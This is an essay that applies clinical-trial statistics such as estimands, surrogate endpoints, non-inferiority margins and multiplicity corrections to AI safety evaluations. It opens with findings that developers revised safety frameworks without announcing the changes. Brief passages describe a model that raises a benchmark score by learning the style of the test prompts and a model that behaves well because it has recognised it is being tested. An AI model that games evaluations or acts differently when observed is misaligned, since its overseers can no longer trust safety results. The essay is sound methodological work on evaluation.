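In a safety framework, an AI developer states which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. The framework is the closest thing most developers have to a trial protocol, but they can rewrite it whenever they like, which they could not do with a registered protocol.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced how commitments changed across every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Eight of the revisions, containing 392 material changes in total, came with some explanation from the developer, such as a changelog or a blog post. These explanations left out 30% of the changes entirely. For another 34%, they mentioned that something in the area had changed, but not what or in which direction.

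Changes to evaluation methods were especially hard to spot. The developers gave no hint of 41% of them in their explanations, compared with 18% of changes to thresholds and testing triggers.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If vague mentions count as unannounced, developers left 70% of these changes unannounced, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. If vague mentions count as announced, the figures are 33% and 30%. Developers therefore seem to be vaguer about weakening a commitment, but hardly more likely to leave the change unmentioned. All these figures depend on fine judgments about wording. Zhu made the final decisions, and the only independent checks came from versions of Claude, a model made by one of the companies in the study.

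In September 2025 Google DeepMind revised its threshold for when a model's contribution to AI research would count as dangerous. The threshold changed from AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions, but this revision removed the definition's only number. The older text also covered a model that "can" be used to speed up AI development, which an evaluation before release can establish. The newer text covers only a model that "has been used" to do so, which such an evaluation can hardly establish.

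xAI dropped a metric outright. Its framework of December 2025 made deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. This was a lenient limit, since a model could lie almost half the time and still pass, but anyone with access to the model could check it. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general requirement to judge whether each risk was acceptable. Zhu found no published explanation for this change or for any of xAI's other revisions.

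OpenAI's framework covered persuasion until April 2025, and the most severe risk level described a model "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" against their own interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three categories, and persuasion is not among them. OpenAI said that the framework covers a specific class of severe harms and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". According to Fortune (2025), it planned to handle them by restricting political uses in its terms of service and monitoring for violations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reason for removing persuasion unconvincing. The reason is hard to reconcile with the old definition, because a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests would surely be capable of severe harm. But OpenAI announced the change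 and gave a reason, so this was not outcome switching.

Anthropic also revised its threshold for AI that automates research more than once in 2026. In February it defined the threshold partly as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April it explained that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In July it revised the threshold again "to better track the threat model of concern". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer uses 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Models also meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a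 competitive cost.

Anthropic published marked-up copies of the April and July changes, but not of the much larger February rewrite. Zhu judged that the company's explanation of that rewrite failed to identify 58 of 86 material changes, counting vague mentions as failures. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its earlier threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Redefining a threshold as models approach it is much like redefining a trial endpoint after seeing some of the data. The timing does not prove a bad motive, because a vague threshold causes the most trouble when a model gets close to it. Anthropic also published a report on the model's sabotage risks, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold requiring one.

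Developers sometimes edit a framework without changing its version number. Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework in March 2025, and Zhu found two material changes in the new text. One narrowed the framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most capable existing systems to only those that exceed them.

### The missing count

Nobody appears to have counted switched metrics in AI safety reports as COMPare did for clinical trials. Zhu's study comes closest, but it covers the frameworks, not system cards. The cases above cannot be used to estimate an equivalent of COMPare's 87%, because people noticed them for being unusual or important.

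Such a count would be difficult because few safety evaluations have a dated plan. An auditor could compare each system card with the one before it, but a test that disappears may have become too easy to be useful, or the developer may have run it and left out the result. Developers also differ considerably in how they report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which recommends that they register in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk.

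A change of test is easy to identify when the developer named the original in advance. The first version of Anthropic's policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its most recent evaluations had used different tasks, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic said the new tasks were a stronger test, and it rewrote the policy to remove the ambiguity.

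## Choosing the primary endpoint and the result that would count as safe

Developers can name a test in advance, as Anthropic did for autonomy, and still leave unclear exactly what it will measure. Clinical trialists specify this in an estimand, an exact statement of the quantity they want to estimate. Under the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an addendum to the 1998 guidance, researchers define the estimand first, then choose the design, data and analysis to fit it.

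### Writing the estimand

An estimand has five attributes. The right-hand column of the table shows what a laboratory might write for each if it wanted to know whether a new model gives malicious users more help than the one it already sells.

| Attribute | In a drug trial | In a comparison of two models |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The patients the question is about | Harmful requests of the kind that persistent users type into the chat product |
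| Treatment | The drug and its alternative | The new model and the old one, each with the usual instructions, tools and sampling settings |
| Variable | What the team records for each patient | Whether any of ten attempts at a request produces usable instructions |
| Intervening events | Patients stop taking the drug or add another | The model refuses, crashes or runs out of time |
| Summary measure | The difference in average blood pressure, for example | The difference between the two models' percentages |

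Leaving out one attribute can make a published number ambiguous. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts, and on 4 of the prompts the model gave at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The card does not give the total number of harmful responses, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one, to 1.2%, if each produced five. A claim about deployment needs the rate per response because users receive individual responses.

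Intervening events take the most thought. The FDA calls them "intercurrent events" and defines them as events after treatment begins that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. It distinguishes them from missing data. If a patient stops taking the drug, that may be evidence about the drug, but if the trial ends before the patient's final visit, the data are just missing. Likewise, if a model gets stuck in a loop until its time runs out, that is evidence about the model, but if the laboratory's network fails, the team should run the prompt again. The logs therefore have to record why each run stopped.

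The FDA describes five strategies for handling intercurrent events. In a test of dangerous biological knowledge, the main intercurrent event is a refusal, and evaluators would measure something different under each strategy.

| Strategy | What the evaluator does about a refusal | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Lets the user carry on and scores the final answer | What does a user end up with? |
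| Hypothetical | Tests a version of the model that does not refuse | What could someone learn if the safeguards failed? |
| Composite variable | Counts the refusal as a wrong answer | What does the model give out as sold? |
| While on treatment | Scores the conversation up to the first refusal | What does the model reveal before it refuses? |
| Principal stratum | Uses only questions that neither model would refuse | Which model knows more where both answer? |

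Dropping each model's refused questions is none of these, and it can reverse a comparison. The model in the earlier example of 200 biology questions scored 75% with its refusals dropped and 60% with them counted as wrong. A new model that refused nothing and answered 140 questions correctly would score 70% either way, so it would look less dangerous than the earlier model by the first method and more dangerous by the second. The FDA warns against the same mistake in clinical trials, where the patients who stay on one drug may differ from those who stay on another.

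Some AI studies already fix these rules in advance. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026), a benchmark of software for getting structured output from models, keeps failed calls in an "intention-to-run" denominator. The name adapts medicine's intention-to-treat principle, under which researchers analyze every patient they assigned to a drug, including those who never took it. Gringras used a mixed rule in the study of scaffolds, counting unreadable multiple-choice answers as wrong but excluding empty responses. The 625 empty responses made up only 1% of the 62,808 records. But if they had all come from one of the four setups, they would have made up 4% of its records, and excluding them could have shifted its score by more than the 2 points that Gringras treated as unimportant.

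Crashes cause a further problem when a laboratory hopes to show that two models are equally safe, because they can make the models look more alike than they are. The FDA notes a similar effect in drug trials, where patients in two arms can look more alike after they stop the drugs or start taking something else, even if the drugs differ. Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests and the new one to 7.5%. If a fifth of each model's calls time out and count as harmless, the measured rates will be 4% and 6%, and the gap will shrink from 2.5 points to 2. Counting the timeouts as harmful would shrink it by the same amount, so it is better to rerun them and to set a maximum share of failed calls above which the evaluation is void.

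### Surrogates and the arrhythmia trial

A precisely defined estimand can still be the wrong quantity to estimate. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) separates the theoretical estimand, the quantity researchers care about, from the empirical estimand, the quantity they can compute from their data. In its child welfare example, the theoretical estimand is a child's risk of harm if officials screen out a report, and the empirical estimand is the chance that someone reports the child again. Using the second in place of the first assumes that a new report is a reasonable proxy for harm.

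Medicine calls such a proxy a surrogate endpoint, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a famous example of the danger of relying on one. Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients who have many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, and the beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a lethal loss of rhythm. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that suppressing the extra beats with drugs therefore seemed sensible. The article also discusses Holman's argument that the episode was a case of massive sponsorship bias, in which drug companies' financial interests played a large part.

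The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 survivors. Doctors first tried to suppress each patient's extra beats with one of three drugs. They succeeded in 1,727 patients (75%) and randomly assigned only those patients to receive either the drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already worked on the surrogate endpoint, suppression of extra beats, for everyone in the comparison.

After an average of ten months, 33 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (4.5%) had died of an arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of 725 on placebo (1.2%). Counting deaths from all causes, 56 patients on the drugs (7.7%) and 22 on placebo (3.0%) had died, or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped giving the two drugs. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and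 26 among 743 on placebo.

The trial would have counted as a success if the investigators had registered suppression of extra beats as their primary endpoint and reported it faithfully. Pre-specifying an endpoint stops a team from changing it later, but does not make it a good measure.

The extra beats did predict death, but it was wrong to infer that removing them would remove the danger. AI developers make the same inference when they train a model to refuse more of the requests in a benchmark and conclude that it will do less harm. Models that refuse more may well be safer on the whole, but a developer can also raise the refusal rate by teaching a model to recognize the style of the benchmark's prompts. Justifying the surrogate would require evidence that changes in the benchmark score correspond to changes in harm after release.

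According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors later made a different mistake with the same trial by extending its result from heart attack survivors to people with other kinds of heart disease, without direct supporting data. The trial's investigators had written in 1989 that they did not know whether the result applied to other patients. Similarly, a benchmark that tracks real harm in chatbots would need checking again before anyone used it on agents that run programs and send email.

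### What novice uplift scores can stand in for

Uplift studies measure something closer to real harm than benchmarks do, because they test people using models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. The tasks came from eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons, all done on a computer, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

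Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On a virology troubleshooting test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts.

The abstract describes the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the number of right answers per wrong one, and they grow faster than accuracy. Accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher with assistance, or roughly three and a half times as high. Any of these could be a legitimate summary measure, but a team that has not chosen one beforehand can pick the most or the least alarming.

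Other details limit the comparison. Six of the eight sets rest on the same ten people, who each answered many questions. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the virology test. On the one set where the models gave no advantage, a long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. They also tested four models alone on that exercise and scored refusals as zero. Two of the models refused most or all of the prompts, so the models' average reflects refusals as well as knowledge.

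The study's figure on safeguards also depends on a definition. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting dangerous information. In the body of the paper, this is the share whose written responses gave no indication of difficulty, so it would include anyone who struggled with a refusal but did not mention it.

Scores like these are fairly direct evidence about whether a novice can correctly answer hard biology questions. They are weaker evidence about whether a novice could grow a virus, which takes manual skill and noticing when something has gone wrong. They are even weaker evidence about whether anyone would carry out an attack. Zhang and colleagues call whether this performance transfers to physical laboratories an urgent open question, and the research group Active Site has run a laboratory trial to investigate it.

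Someone who cannot answer the questions probably cannot do the work, so a low uplift score can support a claim of safety, but only if the participants were good at getting help from the model. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, which suggests that the novices used them badly. A low score could therefore reflect poor use of the model, and it might rise as people get more practice.

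Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, ask researchers to check whether an outcome captures the ability they care about or only a narrow proxy that is easy to score. One of their worries is that AI can raise scores through fluent or wordy answers. Zhang's participants did write about 38 more words per response with a model, but on several of the tests they had to select the correct statements from a list, so extra words could not raise their scores. The weakness of this format is that people doing real laboratory work don't have a list of options to choose from.

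### Composites, averages and ceilings

A laboratory that cares about several kinds of harm may want to use a composite endpoint, one measure built from several events or scores. Pooling makes rare events easier to study and leaves only one test to run, but common, mild events can outweigh rare, serious ones. Suppose that in 10,000 conversations the old model makes 50 insulting remarks and gives usable weapons instructions twice, while the new one makes 30 insulting remarks and gives the instructions ten times. The total falls 23%, from 52 to 40, although the serious failures have increased fivefold. A composite is therefore suitable as a primary endpoint only if its parts are about equally bad, and the laboratory should also report each part separately.

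Scores from different benchmarks are even harder to combine. Gringras estimated how reliably a composite of four safety benchmarks would distinguish between models, on a scale where 0 means the differences are all noise and 1 means they are perfectly stable. The estimate was 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to prove the composite is useless, but Gringras reasonably concludes that nobody should base a decision to release a model on it.

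Averages hide bad cases in a similar way. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests in nine equally common categories and 41% in the tenth, its average is 5%. In Gringras's data, one scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made Llama 4 do 18.8 points better on the same items. Those changes average to a gain of 1 point, which looks like almost no effect.

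Making the worst category the primary endpoint prevents an average from concealing a failure, but it biases the result upward because the worst score partly reflects chance. If a model's true failure rate is 5% in each of ten categories and the laboratory tests 100 prompts per category, the worst category will show about 8.6% on average. A fair plan would retest the worst category on new prompts, or use enough prompts in every category to make the effect of chance small. When the possible harm is severe, this pessimistic bias is a smaller problem than a concealed failure.

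Tests can also be too easy or too hard to separate two models. Suppose 95% of a benchmark's prompts are so blunt that every model refuses them, and the old model refuses 90% of the rest while the new one refuses 70%. This ceiling effect shrinks a 20-point drop on the prompts that matter to a 1-point drop in the overall score, from 99.5% to 98.5%. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested eight models for statistical equivalence on 62 questions where all of them had reached the ceiling. Equivalence is easy to reach at a ceiling and is weak evidence of how the models would compare on harder questions.

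In tests of dangerous capabilities, a floor effect is worse than a ceiling effect. If an agent scores only when it finishes a 20-step task, a model that completes 4 steps and one that completes 19 both get zero. The laboratory would report no change just before the model became able to do the whole task. It can avoid both effects by trying the prompts on older models first and keeping enough of those with mid-range scores, as long as it finishes this selection before it tests the new model.

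### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Once the laboratory has chosen its metric, it needs a rule for deciding which results count as safe. Suppose it sends 100 harmful requests to each model and gets 5 harmful answers from the old one and 10 from the new one. The rate has doubled, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 percentage points better to 12 worse. The laboratory could accurately report "no significant difference" even though the data are compatible with a large increase in harmful answers.

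A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the new model is worse by at least some margin unless the laboratory has strong enough evidence to reject that. This margin is the largest difference that the laboratory will treat as unimportant, and it must be fixed before the laboratory sees the data. The laboratory then computes a 90% confidence interval for the increase in harmful answers and claims non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies below the margin. A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, so this is a one-sided test at the 5% level.

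To claim that two models are equivalent, the laboratory also has to show that the new one is not better by more than the margin. This procedure, called two one-sided tests (TOST), requires the whole 90% interval to lie between minus and plus the margin. Safety claims usually need only non-inferiority, because it is not a problem if the new model is much safer. Equivalence suits a claim that a change, such as a new scaffold or LLM judge, makes no difference.

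The table applies a 2-point margin to four invented results.

| Prompts per model | Old model's harmful answers | New model's harmful answers | Increase in points (90% interval) | Significantly worse? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 6% | 1 (−2.7 to 4.7) | No | No |
| 2,000 | 5% | 5% | 0 (−1.1 to 1.1) | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 5% | 9% | 4 (2.7 to 5.3) | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 5% | 6% | 1 (0.5 to 1.5) | Yes | Yes |

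The evaluation with 200 prompts is inconclusive, though a developer could present it as reassuring. With 10,000 prompts, the new model is worse, but by less than the laboratory had decided would matter. Gringras found this kind of result for ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. ReAct lowered safety by 0.8 points, which was significant (p = 0.017) but also equivalent within the registered margin of 2 points. Gringras rightly reported both findings.

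Few developers set a margin when they claim that two models perform alike. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Amogh Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model (a version that takes less memory to run) was about as good as the original. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number computed from the results.

Singh also compared compressed models with their originals question by question, across 1,707 pairings of a model and a test. In 145 pairings the two versions had the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. A new model could likewise match the old one's refusal rate while answering harmful requests that the old one refused. A good secondary endpoint would be the share of prompts on which the new model fails and the old one did not.

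Passing a margin chosen after seeing the results proves much less than passing one set in advance, because a team can always find a margin wide enough to contain the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the smallest margin each result would have passed only as a limit on how large the effect could be, without claiming equivalence. Where the limit is too wide to be useful, it calls the result inconclusive.

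Kelly and colleagues set the significance level at 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. This makes sense for a claim that AI helps people, but it makes harm easier to miss, as corrections for multiplicity do. A study with 80% power to detect uplift at the 5% level has about 50% power at 0.5%. In a non-inferiority test, however, a stricter level makes it harder to claim safety.

### How many prompts the test needs

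Suppose both models really give harmful answers to 5% of requests, and the laboratory wants an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a 2-point margin. If it sends a separate, independent set of prompts to each model, the number it needs for each is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% test and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The product 0.05 × 0.95 is the variance of a yes-or-no result at a rate of 5%, and the 2 is there because both models' rates are uncertain. The margin is squared, so halving it to 1 point quadruples the requirement to about 5,870 prompts per model. If the margin stays at 2 points but the new model's true rate is 6%, the laboratory needs roughly 6,400 prompts per model, because the true difference is only 1 point below the margin.

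Equivalence takes more prompts because the result has to pass two tests, so the 0.842 becomes 1.282 and the number of prompts required rises to about 2,030. Singh's tables of sample sizes for equivalence use 0.842, so a team that followed them would have about a 60% chance of passing both tests instead of 80%.

Sending the same prompts to both models reduces the number of prompts needed. The share of prompts on which the two models' results differ then replaces 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 in the formula. If that share is 4%, about 620 prompts are enough. Singh found that pairing cut the number of prompts needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark.

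The required number of prompts rises again when prompts resemble each other. Benchmark authors often write many variants of one template, and a model that fails on one variant is likely to fail on others. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, which raises the requirement from 1,470 prompts to about 5,000. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a model that represents the clustering directly.

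### What a clean result allows a laboratory to claim

Some safety tests produce no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would still get through 300 independent trials without a failure 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Zero failures in 300 trials is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 1%. With zero failures on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, the upper limit falls to 0.57%, or one in 174.

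Kaur uses this arithmetic to work out what a laboratory can claim from a red-team evaluation, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For each claim, the table gives the number of independent prompts the model must get through without a failure.

| Claim | Harm rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
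| The odds that the rate is half this, and not this, rise tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Those odds rise a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur argues that a clean run on AdvBench is good evidence that a model fails on fewer than 1% of such prompts, and that developers could claim more for it than they do. The same run can't rule out harms that occur once in 10,000 prompts, because it supports only an upper limit of one failure in 174. Comparing two models is harder still, and showing that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

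A rule that demands zero failures can reject a model whose true failure rate is acceptable. A model with an acceptable failure rate of 0.5% would get through 520 prompts without a failure only 7% of the time. If the rule instead allowed up to 12 failures in 2,000 prompts, that model would pass about 79% of the time, while a model with a 1% failure rate would pass only about 4% of the time. A laboratory that registers a zero-failure rule with too few prompts will be tempted to explain away the first failure it sees.

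Expert testers who adapt their attacks can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign also succeeded against 90% of acceptable models, its failure would provide no evidence either way. The team therefore has to know how often its methods work, which it can partly measure on a model known to be dangerous. It must also count a campaign of a hundred linked attempts as one trial.

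Kaur acknowledges several limits to these results. The power calculations use assumed harm rates because developers have published few real ones. The eight benchmarks in the analysis measure different things, and one measures excessive refusal. The method also assumes that trials are roughly independent, and a clever enough adaptive attack might cause harm at a rate above the calculated limits. More seriously, a clean result limits the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test, and it places no limit on the rate after release without some further assumption. If a model behaves well because it has recognized the test, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

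### Who should set the margin

Statistics can show how many prompts a margin requires, but the choice of margin depends on how much extra harm people are willing to accept. Gringras and Singh both used 2 percentage points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* used 5, with checks at 3 and 7. The relative increase that these round numbers allow depends on the starting rate. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests, a 2-point margin allows an increase of two-fifths. If users send it a million harmful requests a year, that is 20,000 more harmful answers. If the starting rate is 0.1%, the same margin allows it to rise to 2.1%, which is 21 times as high, so rare harms need a relative margin or a fixed upper limit.

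Kaur bases the required strength of evidence on how bad each kind of error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a test that finds no harmful responses must shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of one in 10,000. Whoever sets the standard must state openly how much worse one error is than the other, but the method does not determine what that ratio should be.

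The developer is badly placed to choose that ratio alone, because it would lose the most from a delay, while an unsafe release would mostly harm other people. It also knows its own earlier results and can guess which margin the new model will pass. But outsiders deciding alone might ask for a margin of zero, and if the two models are equally safe, no finite test can be expected to show that the new one meets it. It would be sensible for the developer to propose a margin and justify it in terms of harm, and for a regulator or an independent evaluator to accept or tighten it before testing begins.

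Whoever sets the margin should also keep the same reference model across releases. If each release may be up to 2 percentage points worse than the one before, five releases can raise the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 15% even though each one passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* gives a similar warning about small effects that accumulate over repeated rounds. Comparing every new model with the same reference model, or with an absolute limit, prevents this gradual increase.

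## Adjusting for several metrics

A laboratory with one primary endpoint and one margin has a single test to pass. Some laboratories will want to judge a model on several metrics, because no single metric covers all the harms that concern them. Before seeing the results, they should choose a rule for combining them into one conclusion.

Suppose the new model from the earlier invented laboratory does worse than the old one on all five metrics, with p-values of 0.004 for refusing harmful requests, 0.012 for resisting jailbreaks, 0.020 for biased answers, 0.030 for agreeing with users' mistakes and 0.200 for falsely claiming to have used a tool. Taken one at a time, the first four declines are significant at the 5% level. The laboratory could report four, two, one or no significant declines, depending on how it adjusts for multiplicity.

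### Two ways to count errors

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family, a set of tests that a team treats as belonging together. For five independent tests of an unchanged model, this is the 22.6% calculated earlier. A procedure that controls the rate at 5% reduces it to 5% or less.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient standard than the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results a team declares significant, counted as zero if it declares none. Roughly, a laboratory that screens 200 metrics at a 5% false discovery rate and flags 40 should expect about two of the flags to be false. If no metric has really changed, every flag is false and the two error rates are equal.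 Otherwise the false discovery rate is lower, so controlling it takes less evidence per metric.

Controlling the family-wise error rate makes sense when a single false alarm could change a decision, such as whether to delay a release. Controlling the false discovery rate is better for screening a long list of metrics when someone will investigate each flagged metric.

### Correcting by rank

The table shows the limit that each p-value has to meet under four common procedures.

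| Metric | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm and Hochberg | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Jailbreaks resisted | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Biased answers | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Agreement with mistakes | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| False claims of tool use | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Significant declines | | 1 | 2 (both) | 4 |

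Under the Bonferroni correction, the laboratory divides 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 1%. Only the decline in refusals meets that threshold. The laboratory may also split the 5% unevenly, as long as it fixes the shares in advance. If it gave 2% to jailbreaks, its main concern, and 0.75% to each of the other metrics, it would report declines in both refusals and jailbreaks.

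Holm's procedure starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with the Bonferroni limit. If that result is significant, the laboratory divides 5% by four for the next one, because at most four metrics could still produce a false alarm. It then divides by three, and continues this way until a p-value exceeds its limit. Here the third p-value, 0.020, is above 0.0167, so the laboratory stops after finding two declines. Holm's procedure never finds fewer significant results than an equal-split Bonferroni correction, and the FDA considers it preferable in many cases in its 2022 guidance.

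Hochberg's procedure uses the same limits but starts from the largest p-value. As soon as one result meets its limit, the laboratory declares that result and every result with a smaller p-value significant. Here 0.200, 0.030 and 0.020 miss their limits and 0.012 meets its limit, so the laboratory again reports two declines. But if the p-value for false tool claims had been 0.049 instead of 0.200, the laboratory would have reported all five declines under Hochberg and still only two under Holm.

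The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The laboratory ranks its five p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each by multiplying its rank by 1% (5% divided by five tests). It then finds the largest p-value that does not exceed its limit and declares that result, and every result with a smaller p-value, significant. This is the fourth p-value, 0.030, which is below its limit of 0.040, so the laboratory reports four declines.

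*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven strategies for adjusting for several metrics in AI evaluations, including using no correction at all. When a developer tests its own model for harm, the strictest correction detects the fewest problems. A developer that had not committed to a procedure could therefore choose how many problems to report.

### Correlated metrics

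Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of at least one false positive however the tests are related, because they rely only on the fact that this chance cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. Hochberg's procedure is safe for independent tests and usually for positively correlated ones, but according to the FDA it fails for some negatively correlated tests.

Metrics in a safety evaluation can easily be negatively correlated. Suppose the laboratory scores the same responses for harmful help and needless refusals. No response can be both, so a sample that happens to contain more of one will tend to contain less of the other. The laboratory should then use Holm, which here gives the same result as Hochberg.

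Benjamini–Hochberg provably controls the false discovery rate for independent tests and for a particular kind of positive dependence. A stricter version controls it under any dependence by dividing every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.28 when there are five tests. According to *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020), such worst-case methods usually lose a lot of power. In the example, the stricter version would lower the limits for the two smallest p-values to 0.0044 and 0.0088, and the laboratory would report one decline instead of four.

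Statisticians had long conjectured that the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also controlled the false discovery rate for two-sided tests with normally distributed errors, however correlated. Dobriban disproved this in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026). In the counterexample, the rate approaches about 1.16% as the number of tests grows, slightly above the intended 1%, according to Sun's *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* (2026). Lei showed in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) that the worst case can be many times the chosen level, but only when that level is extremely low. One-sided tests keep the guarantee if no correlations are negative, so under that condition a laboratory that only wants to know whether a model got worse can avoid the problem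 by testing only for that.

A bigger concern is that the 5% is an average over many evaluations and may not hold in any one of them. Sun also studied very large sets of tests with typical correlations of about 0.1. The average share of false discoveries stayed close to its expected level, but its standard deviation from one data set to the next was about 60% of that level. If one evaluation has four flags, the false share can only be 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the laboratory cannot tell which.

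Positive correlation makes the family-wise corrections stricter than necessary. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated four equally good models taking the same test. Comparing every pair without correction gave at least one false positive 19.2% of the time, less than the 26.5% expected from six independent tests. Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%. Resampling methods recover some of the lost power by estimating the correlations from the data. The FDA cautions that these methods usually need large samples, but this is much less of an obstacle for an automated evaluation with thousands of prompts than for a drug trial.

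In the same simulations, ignoring the resemblance between related prompts made the standard error too small, and therefore the p-values too small as well. The standard error was off by an average factor of about 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the setting. If the laboratory's standard error was too small by a factor of 1.4, its p-value of 0.004 should have been 0.04, and even the decline in refusals would not pass Bonferroni. The laboratory has to fix this sort of error before it applies any correction for multiplicity.

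### Testing in a fixed order

A laboratory that ranks its metrics in advance can avoid dividing the 5% among them. In fixed-sequence testing, it tests each metric in order at the full 5% and stops at the first result that is not significant. The method works however the metrics depend on one another. With the metrics in the order listed above, the laboratory would find four declines and stop at the fifth metric. If it had put false tool claims first, it would have stopped there and reported no declines, even though the other four p-values were all 0.030 or lower. The FDA gives a similar example, in which a first endpoint with p = 0.59 prevents a trial from claiming success on a second with p = 0.001.

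Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of metrics. Under serial gatekeeping, the laboratory may test the second group only if every metric in the first group is significant. Suppose refusals and jailbreaks form the first group. Both are significant at 5%, so the laboratory can use the full 5% again on the other three metrics. If it uses Holm there, the smallest of the three p-values has to be below 0.0167. It is 0.020, so the total stays at two declines. If the laboratory instead tests the three in a fixed order, it finds two more declines, for a total of four.

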